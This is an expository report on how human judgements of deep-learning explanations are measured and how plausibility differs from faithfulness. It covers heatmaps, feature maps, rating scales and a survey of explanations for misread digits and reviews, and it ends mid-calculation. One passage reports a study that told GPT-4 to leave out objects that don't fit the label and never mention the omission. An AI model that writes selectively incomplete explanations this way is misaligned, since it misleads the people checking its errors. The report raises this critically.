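# Do people find explanations of deep learning failures plausible? How understandability is measured and how it differs from faithfulness

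## Basic terms: failures, explanation techniques, plausibility and faithfulness

Deep learning systems are programs that learn a task from examples, and they can fail. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits may label a "5" as some other digit. Explanation techniques are methods for answering questions such as why the network made this mistake. Some researchers judge an explanation by asking people whether it makes sense, while others test by computation whether it is true of the network. The results can disagree, and much of the dispute in this field concerns how much a person's approval of an explanation is worth.

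Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2023) describe such a digit in *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours*. They trained a network on MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. The network labelled 99.8% of the test images correctly but misread eleven of the fives. In one of these, the strokes at the top curve round on the left and close up on the right, so the upper part looks like the top of a 9. That describes how the digit looks to a person and doesn't answer the engineer's question about the network.

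### Why there is no faulty line to find

Zohdinasab and colleagues call an output like this a misbehaviour, meaning a departure from the system's expected behaviour. For image classifiers, which are programs that assign a label to a picture, a misbehaviour is usually a wrong label. The term is broader than "bug". *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) points out that a wrong classification need not indicate a bug, because a statistical model cannot guarantee 100% accuracy. When there is a bug, it may be in the program code, the underlying software framework or the data.

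The logic of ordinary software is in its control flow, so a programmer can step through a failed run and find the instruction that went wrong. The digit network's code multiplies pixel values by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. It runs the same steps whether it classifies a 5 correctly or not. What distinguishes a 5 from a 9 is in the weights, which no programmer wrote. *Arachne* (2019), which presents a method for repairing networks, says that people introduce faults into code, whereas a network's misbehaviour emerges from training and its developers expect some of it. Its experiments needed many failures, and one way to get them was to stop training early.

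An explanation of a deep learning failure has to start from something other than a line of code, and the techniques below start from the input. A low-level explanation uses raw elements of the input, such as pixels or words, and is usually a heatmap, an overlay that marks the parts credited with the output. A high-level explanation describes the whole input by named features, such as how far a digit slants. Integrated Gradients and LIME produce heatmaps, and feature maps use named features.

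### Integrated Gradients

The gradient of a network's output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. It fails as a measure of the pixel's importance where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the single-variable example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x is given no importance even though it is the function's only input.

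Their remedy is to compare the input with a baseline that stands for the absence of any signal. For images this is usually an all-black picture. Imagine the black picture brightening evenly until it has become the digit. At each stage one computes the gradient for every pixel, then averages the gradients over all the stages and multiplies each average by the amount that pixel has changed:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

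F is the network's score for the label in question, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral follows a straight path between the two images. In the one-variable example, with the baseline at 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is therefore one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a credit of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

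In general, the credits of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the score of the image and the score of the baseline. In practice, the computer approximates the integral with a sum over equally spaced points along the path, and comparing the total credit with this difference checks the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value. The 2023 study of misread digits used 50 steps.

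MNIST digits are light strokes on a black background, so with a black baseline the factor in front of the integral, x − x′, is zero for every background pixel, and those pixels get no credit. If a network misreads a 5 because of a gap in the stroke, the heatmap cannot mark the gap.

The choice of a straight path also needs justification, because other paths and other ways of sharing out credit add up correctly too. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole rise to x₁, the smaller number, while the Shapley-Shubik method, a rival rule from economics, splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either result is somewhat subjective, but they offered a proof that the straight path is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in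 *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply four new sets of axioms that single the method out within a class of such methods. The method remains in use. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) applies it to classifiers that read mammograms. However, its axioms only govern how credit is assigned, and a reader can still draw the wrong conclusion from a heatmap that satisfies them.

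### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier that returns a score, whatever goes on inside. The procedure first divides the image into super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. It makes many altered copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on every copy. Then it fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's score from the patches still present, by minimising

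$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where f(z) is the classifier's score for the altered copy z, and g(z′) is the linear model's prediction from a list of ones and zeros that records which patches remain. The factor π gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original. To keep the result readable, the fit retains only a limited number of patches. Their weights are the explanation: a large positive weight means that, in this neighbourhood, the presence of the patch raised the score for the label.

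The linear model approximates the network only near one image, and the approximation may be poor. If the network is strongly non-linear even close to that image, no set of weights will describe it well, though the misfit can be measured on the altered copies. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a limitation that better fitting cannot remove. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", the presence or absence of patches cannot express the reason, because the tint belongs to the whole picture. Patches cannot express the slant of a digit either. Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same image yield slightly different maps. For the 2023 study, Zohdinasab and colleagues generated 100 altered copies of each digit, compared with 5,000 of each film review in their comparison set.

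### Feature maps

A feature map is a grid whose axes are measurable properties of the inputs, such as slant. It is unrelated to the network layers of the same name. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) introduced such maps as part of a tool that generates test inputs, searches for those that cause failures and sorts them by their features.

People have to choose the features. For the digits, three of the researchers examined 30 images in a pilot, with two of them scoring each image, and then scored 600 more. They settled on boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation, then looked for a formula for each that agreed with the human scores. The number of light pixels correlated with boldness at 0.67, and the summed distance between consecutive strokes correlated with discontinuity at 0.90. For rotation, the best candidate was the slope of a line fitted through the non-black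 pixels, at 0.43. They dropped smoothness because the assessors had agreed on it in only 66% of cases and the best formula correlated with their scores at 0.05. The axis names therefore match what people perceive to different degrees, and a digit's "rotation" on the map is a fairly loose guide to how tilted it looks.

Placing an image is then simple arithmetic. For each feature one takes the measured value f, the smallest and largest values on record and the desired number of divisions GS, computes

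$$GS \times \frac{f - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}$$

and rounds to a whole number. Suppose the number of light pixels ranges from 50 to 250 and the grid has five divisions. A digit with 130 light pixels gets the index 2 on that axis. The other features fix the remaining coordinates, and images with similar values share a cell. For every cell Zohdinasab and colleagues also computed a misbehaviour probability, the share of generated inputs in that cell that made the system fail. They treated a combination of features as failure-prone when this share exceeded 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval exceeded 0.65.

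Feature maps have been presented as a form of root-cause analysis, which somewhat overstates what they can show. Integrated Gradients uses the network's gradients and LIME uses its responses to altered inputs, whereas a feature map uses measurements of the images and a record of which ones failed. It can show that thin, slanting fives often fail, but not whether slant contributed to the failure of a particular five or merely occurs alongside something else that did.

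### Plausibility, faithfulness and understandability

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define two terms that most later work relies on. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness, which some papers call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explicitly separates the two by defining plausibility as being convincing regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation faithful.

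Faithfulness can be defined more concretely for heatmaps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires a map to mark all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Nobody can check this by looking at the map, so researchers use indirect tests, such as replacing the marked pixels and measuring how far the score falls. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, and treats their validation as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simplifies, so it must be inaccurate somewhere. They propose asking how faithful it is, and for which models and inputs, instead of requiring strict faithfulness.

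A deliberately flawed classifier built by Ribeiro and colleagues shows how plausibility and faithfulness can differ. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The snow is a planted cause, a flaw that researchers build into a model or its data so that they know the true reason for its failures. Suppose the classifier labels a husky as a wolf, and an assessor, a person who judges the explanation, sees a heatmap.

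| | The assessor finds it plausible | The assessor does not find it plausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The heatmap marks the snow around the husky. The snow did raise the wolf score, and the assessor, who associates wolves with snow, accepts it as the cause. | The husky stands on pale concrete and the heatmap marks the concrete. It did raise the wolf score, but the assessor sees nothing there to suggest a wolf. |
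| **Unfaithful** | The heatmap marks the husky's muzzle and ears. The assessor agrees that they look like a wolf's, but the output did not depend on the animal. | The heatmap marks a fence post beside the husky. The post had no influence on the output, and the assessor cannot see why it should have. |

Only the map of the snow comes from the experiment; the other three are invented examples that fit the classifier's known behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues showed the real map to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any explanations, 12 students mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might be using, and 10 trusted it to work in the real world. Afterwards, 25 mentioned the snow or background, and 3 trusted the classifier. The explanation was faithful and persuaded people, which is the desired outcome. The heatmap of the muzzle and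 ears is worrying because an assessor who sees only that map cannot tell that anything is wrong.

Where an explanation falls in the table also depends on how "plausible" is defined. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, define it as agreement with human annotations, which in their case outline the object in the picture. By that measure the map of the snow is implausible, since an annotator would have outlined the dog, and the map of the muzzle and ears scores well. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, similarly treat plausibility as fit with human intuition, and conclude that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a problem in the model. That conclusion is sound for the snow map. But an assessor looking for the cause of a mistake may find a bad reason convincing because it would explain the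 mistake. The same person can give opposite answers to "Is this a sensible basis for the label?" and "Is this a believable cause of the error?" about the same heatmap.

Understandability is how well people can make sense of an explanation, and studies also measure it in different ways. The 2023 study counted how often assessors chose an explanation as a possible cause of the failure. Choosing an explanation means endorsing it, so this measure is close to plausibility. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, use a stricter standard, which is whether people come away with a correct understanding of the model. They show that a correct explanation does not guarantee this. In one of their examples, a network judges the sentiment of a sentence, and an attribution method gives the word "memorable" a high score of 0.48. A reader who understands this explanation might reasonably infer that words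 more positive than "memorable" score at least as high, but that rule held for only 3.1% of the words it covered in the test data.

### Three "why" questions

When the engineer asks why the network got the 5 wrong, the question could mean any of three things, which the husky example illustrates. The first is *why did the model give this output?* The pale area at the bottom of the photograph raised the wolf score, and that answer would be the same if the animal had been a wolf. The second is *why is that output wrong?* The animal is a husky, and snow does not determine the breed, though it happened to predict it perfectly in the 20 training photographs. This answer depends on the correct label and the history of the training data, neither of which is in the network's computation on this photograph. The third is *what change would have prevented the error?* The network would probably have classified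 a picture of the same dog on dark grass correctly, and training photographs of huskies in snow might have prevented all mistakes of this kind.

A heatmap can only partly explain why a model gave a particular output. If it is faithful, it shows the engineer where the influential pixels are, but not what about them mattered, such as their brightness, shape or texture. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) illustrates how little a heatmap can explain with two essentially identical maps for the same picture, one of the evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and the other of the evidence that it shows a transverse flute.

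Heatmaps do little to explain why an output is wrong. Practitioners interviewed for *Questioning the AI* (2020) most wanted explanations after a surprising result, and complained that the available tools answered "why" but not "why not". One of them, who worked with highlighted keywords, said that even a conceptual account of how the system worked "wouldn't be able to explain that error". Heatmaps also don't reliably show that an output is wrong. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports that the maps shifted from one hospital to another but did not identify the classifier's mistakes.

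Asking a comparative question can close some of the gap. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and class Integrated Gradients among the methods that answer only the first. This restriction comes more from how the method is usually applied than from its mathematics. Credits in Integrated Gradients are additive, so subtracting the map for "5" from the map for "9" gives the credits for the difference between the two scores. That would show the engineer which strokes favoured the 9 over the 5. It would still compare the digit with a black image, though comparing it with a 5 that the network reads correctly would be more useful.

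That comparison belongs to the question of what change would have prevented the mistake. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) lists this question separately, as "How to Be That", and recommends answering it with the smallest or most practicable changes to the input. LIME partly does this, because it records what happens when patches are removed, but greying out a patch of snow doesn't show what would happen if the snow were replaced with grass. A feature map can suggest a change to try if a neighbouring cell has few failures, and the engineer can then straighten the digit and run the network again. The assessors in the 2023 study could not check explanations this way. They were told to select "a possible explanation for such a mistake", and an answer to any of the three questions would fit that wording.

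## The case for asking people to judge an explanation

Zohdinasab and colleagues held that assessing understandability requires "humans in the loop" rather than computation alone, and there is a good argument for this view. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, describe explanation as an interaction, not a property of statements. What counts as an explanation depends on what the listener already knows and wants to do. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, give the example of a perfect explanation in Spanish, which is useless to someone who reads only English. A heatmap that marks exactly the right pixels but means nothing to the engineer is useless in the same way, and no calculation on the heatmap and the network will reveal the problem.

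*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) compares an untested explanation to a signal that nobody has confirmed receiving. Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those had carried one out, 0.7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, since a paper can contain a user study without mentioning it in the abstract, but they point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave it at 7%.

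Many researchers use automatic scores instead of asking people. Schuff and colleagues tested how well such scores match human ratings, using systems that answer questions from Wikipedia and select sentences as supporting evidence. The public leaderboard for this task ranks systems by how closely their answers and sentences match those that annotators marked. Seventy-five crowdworkers rated the output of ten real systems and five artificial ones, for example on whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5. The leaderboard's main score tracked the ratings less well among later systems than among earlier ones, and some correlations turned negative, as one would expect if teams were optimising for the score. This evidence is early, with only five raters per system, and mostly concerns scores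 that measure agreement with annotators. Schuff and colleagues assumed the explanations were faithful, so their result does not count against testing faithfulness by computation.

In debugging, an explanation is a hypothesis about what to fix. Suppose a heatmap suggests that the network misreads fives whose upper strokes close into a loop. To test this, an engineer has to collect more such fives, retrain the network and evaluate it again. Few people will spend a week doing that for a hypothesis they don't understand or find implausible. An explanation therefore has to be somewhat plausible to get tested and be of any use, though being plausible doesn't make it true.

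Designers also learn from rejections. If most assessors reject an explanation, it gives that audience nothing to act on, however accurate it may be. Comments can show why. For example, one of Schuff and colleagues' crowdworkers complained that an explanation "doesn't really state how it came up with this answer". But a rejected explanation may still be true, like the heatmap of the pale concrete in the husky example, so the engineer should check it before discarding it.

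### Selecting and rating

How informative an approval or a rejection is depends on the question. For each misread digit, the assessors in the 2023 study saw the digit's feature-map values, an Integrated Gradients heatmap and a LIME heatmap, and could select "more than one explanation if they make sense, or none of them". This question suits debugging because it concerns a mistake and allows people to reject every explanation. The answers probably reflect agreement with the assessor's own guess as well as persuasion, since people who hear that a computer misread a 5 will look at the digit and form a theory. A count of selections cannot distinguish an explanation that taught the assessor something from one that repeated what the assessor already thought. It also gives confident and indifferent selections equal weight.

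Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, used ratings from 1 to 5 and split the judgement into several questions. Their method explains an image classifier in words. It finds the ten neurons that most influence the output, describes the visual pattern each detects, and uses GPT-4 to turn the descriptions into a short text. They compared it with an image-captioning program and with NLX-GPT, which writes justifications for answers about images. Ten annotators each rated 30 images paired with explanations. Five were published researchers in explainable AI, and five were non-experts recruited online.

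The captions were the easiest to understand, with an average of 4.32, against 3.71 for the new method and 3.65 for NLX-GPT. But the annotators found them the least convincing, at 2.08, against 2.25 for NLX-GPT and 3.07 for the new method. For example, the caption for a picture that the classifier labelled "library" was "A bookshelf filled with lots of books", which is clear but explains nothing about the classifier. Clarity and persuasiveness are different, and a study that measured only ease of understanding would have ranked the captions first.

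Participants also answered the question "how well do you understand how the decision of the model was taken?" The captions scored 1.94, NLX-GPT 2.21 and the new method 3.17. People can feel they understand a decision and be wrong. Wojciechowski and colleagues note that the answers are subjective opinions and do not measure faithfulness, which they tested separately by masking neurons and parts of the image.

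Their instructions to GPT-4 show why a separate test is necessary. They told it to leave out detected objects that do not fit the label, such as animal heads in a picture labelled "dentist", and never to mention the omission. This probably makes the text more convincing. But when a classifier errs, an object that does not fit may well be the cause, and an annotator who reads only the finished text cannot tell that it is missing.

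### Sufficiency, trust and preference

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed 65 graduate students gradient heatmaps for 20 images, half from a collection of clothing pictures and half from one of animals and vehicles. The students, who had at least a year's experience in computer vision, rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): "The explanation provides sufficient information to understand the model's decision" and "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification".

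Each image came with heatmaps from three networks. Bhusal and colleagues trained one normally, one adversarially (on images altered to mislead it), and one adversarially with an added step that smooths the network's intermediate results. At the end, the students saw the three heatmaps for an image side by side and picked the most comprehensible.

| | Normal training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
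|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating for sufficient information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Mean rating for trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Share of side-by-side choices | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy of the network (clothing; animals and vehicles) | 89.9%; 90.9% | 79.9%; 80.5% | 80.3%; 80.8% |
| Faithfulness score of the heatmaps (clothing; animals and vehicles) | 0.22; 0.20 | 0.21; 0.23 | 0.23; 0.24 |

The sufficiency ratings rose by more than a point between the first network and the third, while the faithfulness scores, which come from a pixel-removal test, hardly changed. The students called the heatmaps from normal training "too noisy" and praised a smoothed one because it "better matches the object". These comments suggest that the sufficiency ratings reflected both how easy a heatmap was to read and how well it matched what the student would have marked.

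The trust ratings are harder to defend as a measure of explanation quality. The students gave the lowest trust to the network with the highest accuracy on ordinary images. They didn't know which network they were looking at, and the other two resist tampering better, but a tidy heatmap evidently raised the students' trust when they had no evidence that the classifier deserved it. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should increase trust only where it is justified. By that standard, a high trust rating is not a good result until someone has checked the classifier.

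Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 study examined misclassified images separately, so their scores do not apply to explanations of mistakes. A heatmap that highlights the object may seem sufficient to explain a correct label but puzzling when the label is wrong.

### Questionnaires

Bhusal and colleagues adapted their two statements from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman and colleagues designed to measure "the degree to which users feel that they understand" a system. The scale also covers detail, completeness, usefulness, accuracy and trust. Its first item began "I understand this explanation" in the draft that Hoffman and colleagues showed to 35 practitioners. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), the item is "Based on the explanations, I understand how the trained model works", which is a much larger claim. A reader could agree with the first version about the library caption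 and disagree with the second.

Hoffman and colleagues report that the items are consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this, was 0.86). This suggests that the items measure a single thing, but it doesn't show that they measure understanding. In a test of whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones, eight volunteers used it to rate explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good versions scored higher, though the difference was only marginally significant. The bad versions were sparse and contained irrelevant details as well as errors, so the test cannot show that the scale would give a low score to an explanation that is fluent and complete but false. Other satisfaction questionnaires are even further from measuring understanding. For example, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) uses the item "I enjoyed the AI agent".

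Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, proposed the System Causability Scale, mainly for use in medicine. They use "causability" to mean how far an explanation gives its user causal understanding in a particular setting. The user rates ten statements from 1 to 5, and the score is the total divided by 50. Some statements concern comprehension, such as "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality". Others concern the interface, such as whether the user could change the level of detail and whether the explanations arrived promptly. High ratings for the interface can therefore offset low ratings for comprehension. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) observes that the System Causability Scale's designers put brevity ahead of absolute validity.

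All ten statements on the causability scale by Holzinger and colleagues are favourable to the explanation. The older System Usability Scale, on which they modelled it, alternates favourable and unfavourable statements. Someone who strongly agrees with everything, out of politeness or inattention, scores 50 out of 100 on the usability scale and a perfect 1.0 on the causability scale. The satisfaction scale has the same weakness, because Hoffman and colleagues dropped its only unfavourable item after many practitioners found it confusing.

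The difference in scoring also makes benchmarks unreliable. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as an average causability score. The figure appears to come from the usability scale, where the average is 68. But a person who is neutral about every statement scores 50 on the usability scale and 0.6 on the causability scale, so a 68 on the first is not equivalent to a 0.68 on the second.

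A rubric avoids some of these problems by replacing degrees of agreement with yes-or-no decisions. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau et al., 2025) presents one for written explanations. Evaluators check, among other things, whether an explanation contains a reason and evidence, and whether it is concise, coherent and plausible. Unlike an average rating, the result shows which requirement an explanation failed. The rubric leaves out fidelity because it concerns a model's inner workings, which evaluators cannot see.

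### How the format shifts the answers

A "none" option can change the conclusion of a study. In the 2026 side-by-side task, the choices for the three heatmaps add up to 100%. The winner got 58%, but the same heatmaps had a mean sufficiency rating of only 3.33, a little above neutral, so some students may have been choosing the best of a poor set. In the 2023 study, assessors used the option to reject everything in more than a third of their answers about digits, and a forced choice would have recorded those answers as votes for an explanation.

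Letting assessors select several explanations means they don't have to choose between two that both seem right, but the totals then depend on how freely each person selects. An assessor who accepts everything adds three selections per question, while a strict one may add none. The totals also don't show a preference, because an assessor who selects two explanations doesn't indicate which was better.

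Showing techniques side by side tends to make differences clearer. Adversarial training with and without smoothing received almost the same trust ratings, 3.14 and 3.08, but when students compared the heatmaps directly, they preferred the smoothed version by about two to one. Part of the gap arises because the students were choosing the most comprehensible heatmap, not the most trustworthy. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* suggests that its versions received similar scores because each participant saw only one. The result of a comparison also depends on the baseline. Suh and colleagues criticise studies that compare a new method with a baseline containing grammatical errors or logical flaws, which almost any method would beat.

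Wording can also prompt assessors to rely on their own expectations. In *Studying the explanations for the automated prediction of bug and non bug*, researchers rated explanations partly on whether they "align with our expectations", which explicitly measures agreement with the rater's assumptions. Vaguer wordings such as "makes sense" probably measure this too, because *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports psychology research showing that people more readily accept explanations that fit their prior beliefs.

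González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, found that people's prior beliefs can change which explanation technique performs better. Participants guessed which answer a reading-comprehension model would give, with the help of words highlighted by Integrated Gradients or by plain gradients. For a good model, whose answers mostly agreed with common sense, they guessed correctly in 84% of cases with Integrated Gradients and 79% with plain gradients. A second model was trained to pick out the first occurrence of the question's last word, so common sense was no help. For that model, their accuracy was 58% with Integrated Gradients and 69% with plain gradients. Someone who only approves or rejects an explanation has even less reason to set prior beliefs aside than these participants, whose predictions could prove wrong.

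### Whether ratings are too subjective

Engineers' own reports are the right data for showing that they find a heatmap convincing, just as patients' reports are the right data about pain. Critics sometimes reject these answers because they are all subjective. That objection is valid when a researcher uses the ratings to support a different claim, such as that the heatmap shows what drove the output, or that the engineers can now predict the network's errors, since self-ratings are a poor guide to performance.

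Subjective answers need not be arbitrary. Schuff and colleagues call the quality of an explanation intersubjective, meaning that similar people respond to it in similar ways, so researchers can measure it objectively within a suitable group. The annotators in the 2024 study agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement was between experts, who rated how convincing the neuron-based explanations were at 3.44, and non-experts, who rated it at 2.70. The overall figure of 3.07 therefore describes neither group well. A rating is evidence of how people like the raters respond, so readers need to know who the raters were. Of the 128 papers with human evaluations that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not even report how many people took part.

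## The 2023 survey of explanations for misread digits and film reviews

The survey by Zohdinasab and colleagues covered only mistakes. They defined understandability as whether assessors saw an explanation as "effectively pointing to a plausible cause of the misbehaviour", so they counted selections. In the rest of the study, they compared how the techniques group failures, without using assessors.

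### Ten misread digits and ten misread reviews

One of the two networks was the digit classifier, which got 99.8% of the test digits right. The other classified film reviews from the website IMDB as positive or negative, and got 88.0% of the test reviews right. Zohdinasab and colleagues randomly picked ten failures of each network. All ten digits were fives misclassified as other digits, and all ten reviews were positive ones misclassified as negative.

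The samples cover very different shares of the two networks' failures. The digit network misread only eleven fives in the test set, so the survey covered nearly all of its failures on that digit. The review network misread 1,924 positive reviews, and the survey used ten of them, or about one in 190. The digits were probably also stranger examples than the reviews, because a network that reads 499 digits in 500 correctly fails mostly on odd ones. A network that gets one review in eight wrong will fail on many ordinary reviews.

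Some of these failures may come from wrong labels rather than from the network. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in public test sets and then showed each flagged example to five crowdworkers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. By that standard, 15 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits and 725 of the 25,000 IMDB test reviews have wrong labels. A network with 99.8% accuracy disagrees with the label on only about 20 MNIST test digits, so the 15 wrong labels could account for a good part of these. If the network is right and the label is wrong, an assessor should reject every explanation of the supposed mistake. Zohdinasab and colleagues do not report checking whether the ten fives were labeled correctly.

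### What the assessors saw and who they were

The assessors saw three explanations for each failure. Integrated Gradients and LIME appeared as heatmaps laid over the digit images and, for the reviews, as bar charts of up to ten words that had contributed most to the positive and negative classifications. The feature map appeared in both surveys as three values. For a digit, these measured its boldness, slope and the gaps in its strokes. For a review, they were the numbers of positive words, negative words and verbs, with verbs used as a rough measure of the text's complexity.

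Zohdinasab and colleagues told the assessors that each five "was incorrectly believed to be another digit by the computer" and let them select any explanations that made sense, or none. The question about reviews was almost identical, but it specified that the computer had mistaken a positive review for a negative one.

Zohdinasab and colleagues chose software engineering researchers as assessors to ensure the quality of the answers. The assessors had up to a week to respond, and each could fill in one questionnaire per survey. The digit survey produced 29 questionnaires and the review survey 19. The total of 48 in the abstract therefore double-counts anyone who took part in both surveys, and the number of people is between 29 and 48. Zohdinasab and colleagues call the assessors experts but do not report how much they knew about deep learning or the three techniques. Surveying experts from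 industry was left to future work.

### The counts

| | Integrated Gradients | Feature map | LIME | None | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Digits** | 87 (30%) | 71 (24%) | 64 (22%) | 108 (37%) | 290 |
| **Reviews** | 125 (66%) | 74 (39%) | 60 (32%) | 25 (13%) | 190 |

The shares in each row add up to more than 100% because assessors could select several explanations. Each questionnaire had ten questions, so the number of answers is ten times the number of questionnaires.

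Zohdinasab and colleagues state in their abstract that experts deemed none of the explanations useful in 28% of cases. This figure pools the 108 and 25 rejections from the two surveys, giving 133 in 480 answers. It depends on how many people filled in each questionnaire, and with equal numbers it would have been 25%. Neither figure describes the results for digits or for reviews well. The experts were also asked what made sense, which is slightly different from what is useful. An explanation can be useful even if no person looks at it. For example, *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) uses explanation techniques, instead of purely random changes, to help a program generate inputs that make a network fail. Riccio worked on both studies.

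Assessors were much more likely to reject every explanation for a digit than for a review, and this gap holds across nearly all the questions. Excluding question 2 in each survey, 28% to 59% of assessors rejected every explanation for each digit, compared with 0% to 21% for each review. Those who selected at least one explanation chose an average of 1.6 for the reviews and 1.2 for the digits.

Integrated Gradients was the most popular technique for nine of the ten reviews. For the digits, Integrated Gradients came first on four questions, feature maps on four and LIME on two, and Zohdinasab and colleagues concluded that no technique was clearly more understandable than the others. They regard heatmaps and feature maps as complementary, since assessors often chose one without the other.

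Digit question 2, which showed the five that looks like a 9 at the top, had the clearest result. The Integrated Gradients heatmap marked the pixels that round off and close the upper loop, and 23 of the 29 assessors chose it. Five chose the feature map, five chose LIME and one rejected all three. Zohdinasab and colleagues attribute this result to the heatmap marking the strokes that make the five look like a nine. The feature map could not show this, because boldness, slope and gaps cannot express a closed loop. But an assessor could easily have noticed the loop before looking at any explanation, and then chosen the heatmap because it matched what they had already seen.

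On question 9, 17 assessors rejected every explanation. The other 12 made 15 selections: nine for LIME, five for the feature map and one for Integrated Gradients. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that this was the most challenging of the ten digits. They report no reasons for the rejections, so the 17 may have found the explanations unreadable, understood them but not believed them, or doubted that the image was a 5. An engineer would respond differently in each case, for example by improving the display if the heatmaps were unreadable or correcting the test set if the label was doubtful.

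### How far the assessors agreed

A total such as 87 out of 290 could arise because all the assessors agreed that Integrated Gradients explained the same three digits, or because a different three-tenths of them accepted the explanation for each digit. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement among several raters, helps distinguish these cases. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

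Zohdinasab and colleagues did not publish a measure of agreement. The kappa values below were calculated for this report from their table, which gives the following numbers of selections for each digit.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Integrated Gradients** | 2 | 23 | 7 | 7 | 15 | 6 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| **Feature map** | 12 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 13 |
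| **LIME** | 10 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| **None** | 8 | 1 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 10 | 13 | 17 | 8 |

The calculation assumes that all 29 assessors answered every question. Zohdinasab and colleagues report that assessors selected an explanation 15 times out of a possible 87 on question 9, which is consistent with this assumption because 29 assessors with three explanations each could make at most 87 selections.

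Choosing Integrated Gradients can be treated as a yes-or-no answer. If k of n assessors chose it for a digit, the share of all pairs of assessors who gave the same answer is

$$P = \frac{k(k-1) + (n-k)(n-k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

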